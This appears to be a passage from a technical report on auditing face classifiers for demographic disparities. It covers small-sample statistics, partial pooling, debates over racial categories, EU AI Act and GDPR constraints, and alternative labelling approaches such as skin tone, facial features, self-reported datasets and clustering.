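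Smaller differences are harder to trust. IBM's service was 4.7 points less accurate for Southeast Asian women than for East Asian women. If the true accuracies were equal, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time. But it was the largest of eight such differences, one for each gender on each of four services. If none of the eight were real and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be this large about 15% of the time. The actual chance is probably somewhat lower because the services were tested on the same faces, but this difference does not establish that IBM's service worked worse for Southeast Asian women.

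In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that chance also inflates other common summaries, such as the ratio of best to worst and the variance across groups. When they simulated testing a model on 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age groups, just because there are more languages. The same problem affects comparisons between label schemes, because part of the gap that disappears when auditors merge groups may have been noise.

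For the variance, Lum and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. IBM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the fourteen groups, and the correction lowers it only to about 5.9. In the example where all fourteen groups have a true accuracy of 90%, the correction removes nearly all the apparent variation.

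The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared its true positive rate across five races and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, with American Indians making up 0.9% of the test set. Without the correction, the 95% intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggested definite disparities by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so there was not enough data to tell whether the model worked equally well for all groups.

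### Intervals and repeated tests

Many audits flag any difference above a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points, regardless of group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a test that accounts for group size. The test uses a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones, which produces a range of plausible differences.

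They compared the two approaches on predictions about US criminal defendants, using 20 random splits of the data. For one small group, a 10-point threshold flagged a disparity in roughly half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence. On census data, the threshold missed a disparity of less than 10 points in a large group, although there was enough data to establish it.

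Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group for which any result could count as evidence. If 90% of all people receive an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the test can show that it does worse than others. By the same arithmetic, if a classifier is right for 90% of faces, an auditor needs at least 35 images of a group, all classified correctly, to show that the classifier works better for that group.

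Testing many pairs of groups produces false alarms even when the classifier works equally well for every group. Fourteen groups form 91 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce between four and five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but requires more images. Detecting a difference between 85% and 90% accuracy then takes about 1,600 images per group instead of 680. Auditors can avoid most of this increase by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results.

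Auditors sometimes add categories to rule out another explanation for a gap. A difference between two races might be due to age if the photographs of one race show more old people. Splitting both races into nine age bands would reveal this but leave few images in each band. Pfohl and colleagues instead examine weighting the data so that the groups have similar distributions of a factor such as age. The auditor can then compare two races directly, without needing a reliable result for every age band. Weighting works poorly if one race has almost no images in some bands, because a few photographs then carry most of the weight.

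### Partial pooling

A merged figure can be a better estimate of a group's accuracy than the group's own figure. Suppose two groups have equally many images, their true accuracies differ by d, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of s. The merged figure is off by d/2 for each group, but it has a smaller standard error, s/√2. Its average squared error is lower whenever

(d/2)² + s²/2 < s², or d < √2 × s

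With 534 images of each group and accuracy near 90%, merging two groups gives a better estimate of each group's accuracy if the true difference between them is below about 1.8 percentage points. With 87 images of each, the threshold rises to about 4.5 points. This is an advantage of coarse categories, but an auditor who has only the merged figure can't tell how large the difference is.

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate and merged figures. It pulls each group's result towards the average of all groups, and pulls small groups further:

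estimate = b × (group's own accuracy) + (1 − b) × (average accuracy)

where b = τ² / (τ² + s²), and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies, which the auditor estimates from the data. If τ is zero, every group gets the overall average, as if the auditor had merged them all. If τ is much larger than s, the groups keep nearly their own figures.

For example, suppose average accuracy is 90% and τ is 3 points. A group of 100 images has a standard error of about 3 points, so b is 0.5 and a measured accuracy of 84% becomes 87%. For a group of 900 images, b is 0.9 and the same 84% becomes 84.6%.

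Statisticians use the method widely. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, notes that separate estimates can exaggerate differences between small groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from repeated clinical trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate ones. It also notes that regulatory guidance proposes pooled estimates.

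However, pooling also shrinks real differences. If the classifier's true accuracy for the group of 100 is 78%, the pooled estimate will average 84%, which hides half of the 12-point shortfall. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found this problem in simulations of US school tests, where samples of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students averaged about two per state. Heavy pooling made the intervals more likely to contain the true score, but it increased the error of the estimates when the group differed from those it was pooled with. The paper proposes a method that adjusts the amount of pooling.

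If a system performs unusually badly on a small group, pooling can make the group's result look better than it is. Auditors should therefore publish the group's own figure and its number of images alongside the pooled estimate.

Pooling doesn't always remove the differences between fine groups, though. Le and colleagues used a multilevel model, which pools in this way, and still found wide differences among Asian subgroups of physics students, so small samples are unlikely to fully explain the differences.

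### Finer labels in training and testing

Developers can also train a model with finer group labels, hoping it will work more evenly across groups. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) tested whether this helps, using 2018 California census data. It compared an ordinary neural network with five methods designed to reduce disparities, on tasks such as predicting income or whether someone's commute took more than 20 minutes.

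Wang and colleagues labelled Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. At each level of detail, they measured the largest difference in true positive rate between the finest groups. The finest labels did not always produce the smallest difference. For journey times, the smallest difference, 0.03, came from a method trained with two groups. They suggest that models may overfit small groups by learning accidental features of a few examples, and that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing a label.

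They also tried three ways of handling people in the "Other" race category: keeping them as a group, moving each person to the race of the most similar person in the data, or leaving them out of training. Keeping the group often worked best for predicting employment, but for predicting income, two of the methods did better when the researchers moved people to other groups. The people in this category were not a random mix. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 census also identified as Hispanic.

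How well one group's data could replace another's also depended on the task. Wang and colleagues trained models on one group at a time and tested them on Black women. In predicting income, the models had an area under the ROC curve of between 75% and 77%, whichever group they were trained on. In predicting journey times, the area was 67% after training on Black women and 59% after training on White men.

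Despite the mixed training results, Wang and colleagues advise testing at the finest level possible, adding error bars for small groups and reporting results for the larger group too. Auditors can follow this advice even when a developer trained the model with coarse labels. But the study does not fully answer the sample-size objection, because the researchers treated noisy measurements of small groups as outside its scope and excluded groups with fewer than 300 people from the experiment on Asian and Pacific Islander labels.

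The data were also tables of facts such as age and education, not photographs. The models received each person's race as an input, whereas a face classifier usually receives only the image. The training results may therefore not carry over to faces, but the advice on testing does not depend on the type of data.

### Whether to use racial categories at all

Some scholars object to racial categories whatever their level of detail. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that races in the United States are ranks in a social hierarchy created by institutions rather than neutral descriptions of people. In 1923, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, could not become a citizen because he was not White, although he counted as Caucasian. Finer categories are not necessarily fairer, either. The 1890 census separated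 people of mixed ancestry whom it called "mulatto" from those with one-quarter Black ancestry, whom it called "quadroon".

Benthall and Haynes see a dilemma for designers. If designers ignore race, their systems can reproduce racial inequality without anyone measuring it. If they use racial categories, even to make a system fairer, they reinforce the idea that these categories are natural. Benthall and Haynes instead propose software that looks for segregated groups in data on where people live and whom they know. Designers could then use these groups in place of official races when correcting for unfairness.

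In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues agree that researchers have accepted racial categories too easily, but raise three objections to replacing them. Race affects people's lives even though society invented it, so a substitute can miss the inequality that researchers set out to measure. Groups based on housing segregation may make little sense in a study of courts or employment. And people will probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results.

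The second objection applies strongly to face classifiers. A gender classifier has no information about where someone lives, so groups based on neighbourhoods would be a poor guide to its errors. Hanna and colleagues instead ask researchers to treat race as having several dimensions and to say which one they are measuring. For audits of face classifiers, that usually means choosing between perceived and self-reported race.

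Four broad races are as much a social invention as twenty narrow groups, so the concern about entrenching race applies to both. That concern gives auditors a reason to explain where their categories came from and why the audit needs them. Finer race labels also carry the same risk as transgender labels, because others could use them to train software that picks out members of a persecuted group.

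### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of systems that categorise individual people by race, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits, from biometric data such as facial images. It does not mention gender. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired image datasets, so auditors who add race labels to such a test set seem to be within the law. The ban applies to categorising real people, so it probably doesn't affect audits that use software to label generated faces.

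The Act also exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text. A university could therefore build a race classifier for its own research, but a company could not rely on this exemption to sell it. Data protection law applies in both cases.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts racial and ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Gender is not on the list. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the resulting conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law, where a company may need data on race to find out whether its system discriminates, but the GDPR restricts collecting it.

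The AI Act originally gave only the providers of high-risk systems a legal ground to use these data to address bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, moved this rule into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The permission does not oblige these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

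Article 4a sets conditions that make some audits difficult. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Generated faces are a doubtful substitute for photographs, since AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL makes people of the same race look alike. Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, so an organisation could not use this rule to publish a dataset like FairFace, and apparently could not give its labelled photographs to an outside auditor. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it might have to build a new test set to check the next version of its software.

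Independent researchers who neither provide nor deploy a system cannot rely on Article 4a. They need another legal ground, such as the explicit consent of the people photographed.

The regulation does not say how detailed racial categories may be. The "strictly necessary" condition could weigh against fine labels, because they reveal more about each person, or support them if an audit could not find the bias with broad ones. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that the permission remain clearly limited in scope and apply only where strictly necessary. An auditor who wants to separate East and Southeast Asian faces would therefore be wise to record a specific reason, such as earlier results showing that similar classifiers perform differently on the two groups.

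The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package that would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed on their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), that position would open up personal data for AI training and weaken data protection. An article of 17 November listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned.

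## What can be used instead of, or alongside, coarse categories?

Auditors can also group faces by skin tone, by features such as eyelids and hair, by what people report about themselves, or by clusters that software finds in the images. One test set can include all four kinds of label as well as ordinary race and gender labels.

| Approach | What it reveals | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
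| Skin tone | Gaps between lighter and darker skin, in any country | Differences between faces with similar skin | Low if software measures it, higher with trained raters |
| Visible features | Which features go with more errors | Identity, and rare combinations of features | Seconds of an annotator's time per person |
| Self-reported detail | Results for people whom observers misjudge | People who do not take part | Recruitment, pay and checks on fraud |
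| Discovered clusters | Failures that nobody had a label for | Groups spread thinly over many clusters | Expert time to work out what a cluster contains |

### Skin tone

Auditors can use a skin tone scale to compare results across countries that define race differently. The Fitzpatrick scale, which Gender Shades used, has six skin types, and the newer Monk Skin Tone scale has ten shades.

*Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) cites mixed evidence on how well people can rate skin tone. Howard and co-authors found Fitzpatrick skin types hard to judge from photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, but Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer gave raters consistent reference points and got ratings that correlated highly with the reference labels.

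Software can compute skin colour without raters. Kärkkäinen and Joo used the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the lightness of the skin in the image, from 0 to 100, and b measures how yellow or blue it is. Lighter skin has a higher angle. A patch with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of 53°, which counts as "light" on the usual six-step scale. If a shadow lowers L to 60 and b stays the same, the angle falls to 34°, which counts as "intermediate". The same person can therefore be in different groups in two photographs.

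The ITA and both scales order skin from light to dark. In 2023, Thong, Joniak and Xiang proposed also recording hue, measured as an angle from red to yellow, because equally light skin can differ in hue. Hue might help with one of Kärkkäinen and Joo's objections, that skin colour cannot separate East Asian from White faces. They based it on the ITA, so it doesn't show whether hue would separate the two groups.

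Their other objection comes from their 2019 test of commercial gender classifiers. Indian faces in their photographs had darker skin than White faces, but two of the four services classified the Indian faces more accurately. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, counting undetected faces as errors.

| Service | White women | Indian women | White men | Indian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92.3 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
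| Microsoft | 82.2 | 86.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Face++ | 88.8 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| IBM | 91.0 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 95.7 |

Microsoft's better results on Indian faces come mostly from detecting more of them. On the faces it detected, its accuracy is nearly equal for Indian and White women and slightly higher for White men than for Indian men. Amazon's service detected every face, but with 534 images per group, its 2.8-point difference for women is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

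The differences between services are stronger evidence. Face++ did 11.8 points worse on Indian women than on White women and IBM did 9.9 points worse, far more than chance would explain, while Amazon did no worse. All four services classified the same photographs, so a buyer could not have predicted from skin tone alone which ones would do worse on Indian women.

Face recognition studies also disagree about how much skin tone matters. Yucer and colleagues cite one study in which skin reflectance had the largest net effect on performance, and another that found no clear evidence that skin tone is the main cause of differences in false match rates.

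### Eyelids, noses, lips and hair

Yucer and colleagues labelled faces by six features: skin type, eyelids, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour. These are divided into 21 categories, such as "wide nose" and "curly hair". One experienced annotator labelled 11,654 people from two face recognition datasets, RFW and VGGFace2, looking at several photographs of each person. This took 10 to 20 seconds per person and 12 days in all.

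Agreement between annotators can't be measured when there is only one. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) had three suppliers label attributes such as hair type, hairstyle and body pose in the same 70 images. Agreement between suppliers was about 70%, which gives some idea of the likely noise in a single annotator's labels.

Yucer and colleagues then tested face recognition models on pairs of photographs from RFW. Half of the pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people, and both faces in a pair had the same label for the feature being tested. They kept only the hardest pairs, so accuracy was lower than it would be in ordinary use. The table shows results for a model trained on equal numbers of people from four races.

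| Feature | First group | Second group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Types I to III: 93.0% | Types IV to VI: 94.2% | 1.2 |
| Lips | Small: 95.0% | Full: 93.2% | 1.8 |
| Nose | Narrow: 94.8% | Wide: 91.0% | 3.8 |
| Eyelids | Other: 93.8% | Monolid (no visible crease): 89.7% | 4.0 |

The skin row averages the published figures for the six skin types. An auditor with only a light/dark split would conclude that the model works slightly better on darker skin. That conclusion is fragile because it depends on type I, which had only 602 pairs, while most categories had 6,000. Without type I, the lighter group is 0.6 points ahead. The eyelid gap is several times larger than the skin gap, with or without type I.

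Some of the gap between eyelid types may come from how the pairs were made. Two people with monolid eyelids often share East or Southeast Asian ancestry, while two people with other eyelids may be of different races, which would make them easier to tell apart.

Comparing people who differ in only one labelled feature reduces this problem. Yucer and colleagues made such comparisons using a second model, trained on a less balanced dataset. Among people with small lips, a narrow nose, straight hair and no monolid, accuracy was 96.5% both for skin types I to II and for types III to IV. Among people with skin types III to IV and the same lips, nose and hair, but monolid eyelids, accuracy was 91.7%, nearly 5 points lower.

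Accuracy was lower for monolid eyelids in all 11 such comparisons. Yucer and colleagues make the same claim about wide noses and full lips, but their results include exceptions. Among bald people with the darkest skin and full lips, accuracy was 91.7% for wide noses and 81.2% for narrow ones.

They also report that results varied more across features than across four races. That comparison is weaker because they took the race accuracies from an earlier paper and selected their own pairs for the features.

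Feature labels can leave people out too. Merging skin types into three groups and dropping hair colour leaves 96 possible combinations of features. Yucer and colleagues report results for 43 of them, because the dataset had few or no people with the others. None of the 43 combines the darkest skin with monolid eyelids, although some people have both.

A list of features also does not include a person's social group, so auditors cannot use it to find out whether a classifier works for American Indians. Yucer and colleagues see this as an advantage because the labels do not directly expose anyone's race. But they chose the features for their correlation with race, so several together can still reveal a good deal about it.

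### Asking the people in the pictures

Meta and Sony have paid people to supply images and describe themselves. *The Casual Conversations V2 Dataset* (Porgali, 2023) describes Meta's 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. The participants agreed to let their data be used to assess the fairness of AI models. They gave their age, gender, language, disability status, physical attributes and location, and trained annotators rated their skin on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Meta (2023) intends the videos mainly for testing models that are already trained.

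The dataset covers only seven countries, which limits what an audit can compare. Three are in Southeast Asia, but none is in East Asia, Africa or Europe. The self-reported fields do not include race or ancestry, so auditors can't use the dataset to measure how well a classifier works for, say, Americans of Korean descent.

The gender field distinguishes cisgender men and women, so an audit does not have to include transgender participants in the averages for men and women. But India has a much higher ratio of cisgender men to cisgender women than the other countries. Unless auditors weight the countries equally, a comparison of all men with all women would partly reflect differences between India and the other countries.

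FHIBE, a dataset introduced by Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI, is smaller but covers more places. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with 44.7% of the images from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. Participants chose from six pronoun categories and reported their skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. They also gave their ancestry by region, with 20 subregions in five regions.

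Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people are more likely to share them publicly than their gender identity. This protects participants but limits audits, because a transgender man and a cisgender man may both report "he/him". An audit that uses only pronouns therefore cannot repeat the comparison in which Scheuerman and colleagues found much higher error rates for transgender men.

#### Payment and consent

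Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the images was 12 times that. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) list the other terms in the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, but they could decline to give their pronouns or ancestry subregion. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment. When someone withdraws images, Sony tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version.

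Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. People of Chinese ancestry could take part if they lived elsewhere, but they may differ from people in China in age, dress or the cameras they use.

FHIBE's terms also restrict what auditors may test. Users may not infer gender or race from the images, or use them to evaluate tools for "biometric categorisation". So an auditor of a commercial gender classifier apparently cannot use FHIBE, although its labels would suit the task well. Permitted uses include testing whether software can find a face or match two faces.

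#### What the extra labels found

Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities when they combined skin tone with ancestry than when they used either alone. Two face detectors both did worst on groups with "he/him" pronouns, but RetinaFace's group had type II skin and African ancestry, while MTCNN's had type IV skin and European ancestry. A race label would have merged the first group with everyone else of African ancestry, and a light/dark split would have merged it with light-skinned people of every ancestry.

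Other labels helped to explain disparities. RetinaFace found the faces of people with "she/her" pronouns more reliably, partly because people with "he/him" pronouns were more often bald. Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, mostly because of errors on grey or white facial hair. A developer who knew only about the age gap might collect more pictures of older people without including enough with such facial hair.

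When Xiang and colleagues asked CLIP to label people's gender, it often mislabelled those whose hairstyle did not fit the stereotype for their pronouns, such as people with "he/him" pronouns and long hair. An audit that used only race and gender labels would average the results for these people with those for everyone else of their race and gender.

The extra labels sometimes explain a skin-tone gap. Models that find people in photographs did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET. For one model, Xiang and colleagues repeated the FHIBE comparison using only images showing most of the body. The differences between skin tones were no longer statistically significant, so the original gap probably came largely from differences in how much of the body was visible.

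#### Small groups and high costs

Age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin type divide FHIBE into 1,234 groups. The largest has 1,129 images and the median group has nine. Participants supplied about six images each, so nine images may show only one or two people. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best and worst groups, they considered only those with at least ten people, which probably excluded more than half of the 1,234.

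Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 broader groups based on age, pronouns and ancestry. According to Hutiri and Hoag, the resulting dataset has too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people.

Xiang and colleagues collected 28,703 images and published 10,318. The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000. That is about $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of 25 Sony staff. At that price, the 680 images of one group needed to distinguish 90% accuracy from 85% would cost about $50,000. Another team might spend less by reusing Sony's procedures.

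Higher pay may also have attracted fraud. Suppliers offered more for people who were hard to recruit, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of strangers. Labels submitted this way are not truly self-reported. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious-looking images. They then checked 400 of the remaining people by hand, found pictures of 14 of them online, and estimated that about 3.5% of all the remaining people had suspicious images too.

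Images that people submit with consent are also easier for models to analyze. People in FHIBE tend to be near the camera and in the middle of the picture, and many models did better on FHIBE than on images from the web. Error rates on FHIBE may therefore understate error rates on everyday photographs, even where the gaps between groups are informative.

### Groups found by clustering

Unlike the first three approaches, automatic discovery doesn't need someone to choose the labels in advance. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content, and software then groups images with similar numbers into clusters. The auditor measures the classifier's accuracy in each cluster.

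The auditor has to find the clusters on one set of images and test them on another. Otherwise, a cluster that looked bad by chance would look just as bad in the test. If accuracy on a cluster is still low with new images, the problem is probably real.

The most detailed recent tests used medical images rather than faces. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied the method to chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. In both, accuracy varied more between clusters than between groups defined by recorded information such as sex and age. On the X-rays, accuracy was below 60% for at least one cluster and near 90% for most.

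*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) is a later, longer study of a classifier for detecting an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The team formed 15 clusters using 22,263 images and tested them on another 22,281. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on sex, age, race, weight, other diagnoses and the type of X-ray. After a correction for repeated tests, 11 of the 15 clusters differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the images.

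#### How the clusters were formed

Part of this larger gap comes from the method. Write zᵢ for the numbers that describe image i, and ŷᵢ for the classifier's prediction. The software chooses the clusters that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(cluster j) × P(zᵢ | cluster j) × P(ŷᵢ | cluster j)^γ

The setting γ controls how much the predictions count. At zero, the software groups images by content alone, while at high values it tends to group images with the same prediction. Bissoto and colleagues set γ to 10 for the X-rays in the 2025 study, after finding that higher values produced larger gaps.

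In the 2026 study, the classifier predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in the worst cluster. About 61% of those patients had one, so accuracy was 61%. The classifier detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. Any group selected for positive predictions shows this pattern.

Bissoto and colleagues list positive predictions as a defining trait of three clusters. Without these three, accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%, almost the same as the 83% to 91% across the sex, age and race groups. The share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detected varied more across the remaining clusters (10% to 50%) than across the recorded groups (39% to 60%), but the classifier's predictions influenced those clusters too.

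The same could happen with faces. If an auditor clusters faces partly by a gender classifier's output, one cluster may consist of faces that the classifier labeled female. Every man in it would be misclassified, whatever he looked like. Clustering with γ at zero avoids this, though it may find fewer failures.

#### Why a cluster may match no social group

The network represents the whole image, including the camera angle and any objects. Many of the X-ray clusters separated front views from side views, or patients with tubes and other devices from those without. The only ethnic label significantly associated with any cluster was Pacific Islander, in a cluster that also had many pacemakers and positive predictions. Bissoto and colleagues could find that association only because someone had recorded patients' ethnicity.

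Some clusters matched nothing in the records. When the researchers replaced their general-purpose network with one trained on medical images, the gaps were similar but the clusters differed. One now contained older patients, and several were associated with lung disease. The clusters therefore depend partly on which network is used.

For face classifiers, clusters might reflect lighting, pose, glasses or image quality. Such clusters would help a developer find failures, but they could not show that the classifier treats people equally, because errors on a group spread over every cluster can go unnoticed. Suppose 2% of the people in each cluster are transgender men, and a classifier is wrong on 30% of them and 5% of everyone else. Every cluster then has an error rate of 5.5%, so comparing clusters reveals no disparity.

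Xiang and colleagues used a related method on faces, searching existing labels for values that often occur with poor results. They found the problem with grey and white facial hair this way. Like Aslam and colleagues' search for a gender classifier's worst results, this method returns groups that people can name, but only from labels that someone has already collected. To find missing labels, auditors could use clustering, have people examine the clusters with the worst results, label whatever the images in a cluster appear to share, and test that label on fresh images.

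### A reporting practice

Auditors can keep these options open by storing the most detailed labels they have for each image and merging them only when they report results. Each kind of label needs its own field, with a note of who supplied it, so that an observer's guess never replaces a person's own answer. For visible features such as hair type, FHIBE keeps both labels if a checker disagreed with the participant.

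The published results should then give the number of images and a margin of error at every level. The table does this for IBM's 2019 gender classifier, using counts calculated from Kärkkäinen and Joo's accuracy figures.

| Level | Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | All women | 3,738 | 3,196 | 85.5 | 84.3–86.6 |
| Merged race | Asian women | 1,068 | 935 | 87.5 | 85.4–89.4 |
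| Race | East Asian women | 534 | 480 | 89.9 | 87.0–92.2 |
| Race | Southeast Asian women | 534 | 455 | 85.2 | 81.9–88.0 |
| Race | Native American women | 0 | – | No result | 0–100 |
| Race | Pacific Islander women | 0 | – | No result | 0–100 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which Bissoto and colleagues also used:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96. The method also works for small groups. If a classifier is right for all nine images of a group, the simpler textbook formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while Wilson's gives a range of 70% to 100%. Both formulas assume that the images are independent, so the interval will be too narrow if a test set has several photographs of each person, as FHIBE does. In that case, auditors should instead repeatedly resample the people and recalculate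 the accuracy.

#### Publishing the rule for a merger

A reader also needs to know what "Asian" means in the second row. Here it combines East and Southeast Asian women. If it also included Indian women, as the US federal category does, the same classifier outputs would give 85.4% (1,368 of 1,602). The grouping rule can be a short list showing which broad label each fine label goes into.

Auditors should also decide in advance when to merge groups. For example, they might merge two groups in the summary if either has fewer than 100 images, but still list both separately in the full results.

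The rule for assigning people to groups has to cover people with more than one label and people who gave only a broad one. Xiang and colleagues count someone with two ancestries in both groups. This keeps people of mixed ancestry in the results, but the group counts add up to more than the number of people, so auditors should also publish how many people there are.

Xiang and colleagues also count someone who answered only "Africa" in every African subregion, which can hide differences between subregions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of 100 people who chose Western Africa, 20% of 100 who chose Northern Africa, and 15% of 300 who chose only "Africa". Counting those 300 people in both subregions gives error rates of 13.75% for Western Africa and 16.25% for Northern Africa, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. A separate row for "Africa, subregion not given" would keep the 10-point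 gap visible.

Some groups may be so small that publishing their results could expose someone. Auditors can withhold those rows and keep the labels in a restricted file, but they need to check that readers can't recover the missing figures by subtraction. The table shows 133 errors on Asian women and 54 on East Asian women, so even if the row for Southeast Asian women were missing, anyone could work out that the other 79 errors were on them. Auditors may therefore have to withhold a second row to protect one small group.
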